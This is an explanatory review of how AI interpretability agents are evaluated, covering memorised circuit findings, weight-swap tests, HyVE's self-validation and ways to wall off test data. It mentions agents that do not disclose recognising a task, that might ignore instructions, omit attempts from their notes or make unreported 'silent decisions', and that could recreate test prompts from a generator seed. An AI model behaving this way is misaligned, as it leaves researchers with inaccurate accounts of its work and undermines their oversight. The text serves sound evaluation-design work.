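In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, to work out what each component of a known circuit does. The agent proposes hypotheses, designs experiments, reads the results and tries again. The team ran it on six published circuit analyses and compared its explanations with those of the human researchers. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total and averaged 4.5 iterations per component.

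This iteration did not consistently improve on a one-shot baseline, in which the same model read a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it rewards agreement with published explanations, which can be wrong. One head in Pythia 160M had the published label "previous token head", but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this discrepancy would lose points under this scoring.

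#### Memorised findings

Agreement with a published explanation is also a poor test if the agent saw that explanation in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles. During the analysis, it did not mention recognising the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms. This is a form of data leakage, because the agent was trained on the explanation its answer is checked against, and holding out new IOI prompts does not prevent it.

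To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, then fell substantially, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. The experiment doesn't show whether, at lower levels of shuffling, the agent could still detect the pattern in the results or used memory to make up for the missing information.

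As a simple control, researchers can ask the agent for an explanation before it runs any experiments, then count only what the experiments add. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers can also renumber them without changing the network's behaviour. An agent that remembers the role of "layer 9, head 9" would then have to find that head again from the evidence.

#### Swapping components

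Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where each head attends, separately swap the weights that determine what it writes, and average the two effects to get a distance between the heads. Groupings are scored from −1 to 1, with higher scores for those that put heads with small distances between them together.

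Groupings by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings. On four of the tasks, agent groupings that scored higher also tended to match the experts' groupings more closely. But the test covers only how the heads are grouped, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe their function wrongly.

Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose between runs, which would reintroduce selection bias. On the acronym task, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but its best grouping scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16.

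#### Weak validation

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the risk of memorisation by using 84 small transformers with known circuits and leaving out IOI. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the evidence refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another. They ran HyVE with four language models.

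| Language model | Correct role labels | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The role labels are less impressive than they look, because there are only five and always choosing the most common one would be right for 44% of components. The task descriptions, which require an account of the whole circuit, show clearer differences between the models.

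The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed and hypotheses that the agent never resolved. This is worrying because HyVE designs its own test, judges the result and moves on once a hypothesis passes. If the test is weak, HyVE will eventually accept a wrong hypothesis. Khan and colleagues could catch such errors because they knew the true circuits, but a researcher studying an ordinary model needs a separate final test that the agent neither designed nor saw.

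### Keeping the test data out of reach

*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a useful starting point from another field. Coding agents repeatedly rewrote statistical models to make them accurate and easy for a language model to understand. Each agent recorded every version's name, idea and scores in a file. To measure understanding, Singh and colleagues used 43 tests during the search and held out another 157.

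A circuit project could copy this arrangement but should enforce it more firmly. The agents kept their own records, and a written instruction told them not to recite the test answers. An agent can ignore an instruction or leave an attempt out of its notes, so it is safer to control access and logging from outside:

1. Give the agent the discovery set, and keep the test set on a separate machine that the agent cannot access.
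2. Have the agent submit its circuit as a list of edges, and let a fixed program on the other machine score it.
3. Let that program write every submission, including failed ones, to a log that the agent cannot edit.
4. Send test results to the researcher only. If the agent must have feedback, use the selection set or a limited reply.
5. Count submissions from all agents together. Ten agents that try 20 circuits each have made 200 attempts.

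The prompt generator needs protection too, because an agent that has the generator and its random seed can recreate the test prompts without opening the test file. Internet access causes a similar problem with published circuits, because the agent can look up what it doesn't remember.

A log of submissions still misses choices inside the agent's code. An agent might drop prompts on which the full model is unsure without reporting it. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) calls these "silent decisions" and describes a tool that finds them by comparing agents' code with their reports. The tool links each decision to the lines of code behind it so a person can check it. It can only examine code that still exists, so researchers also need to keep the scripts from abandoned attempts.
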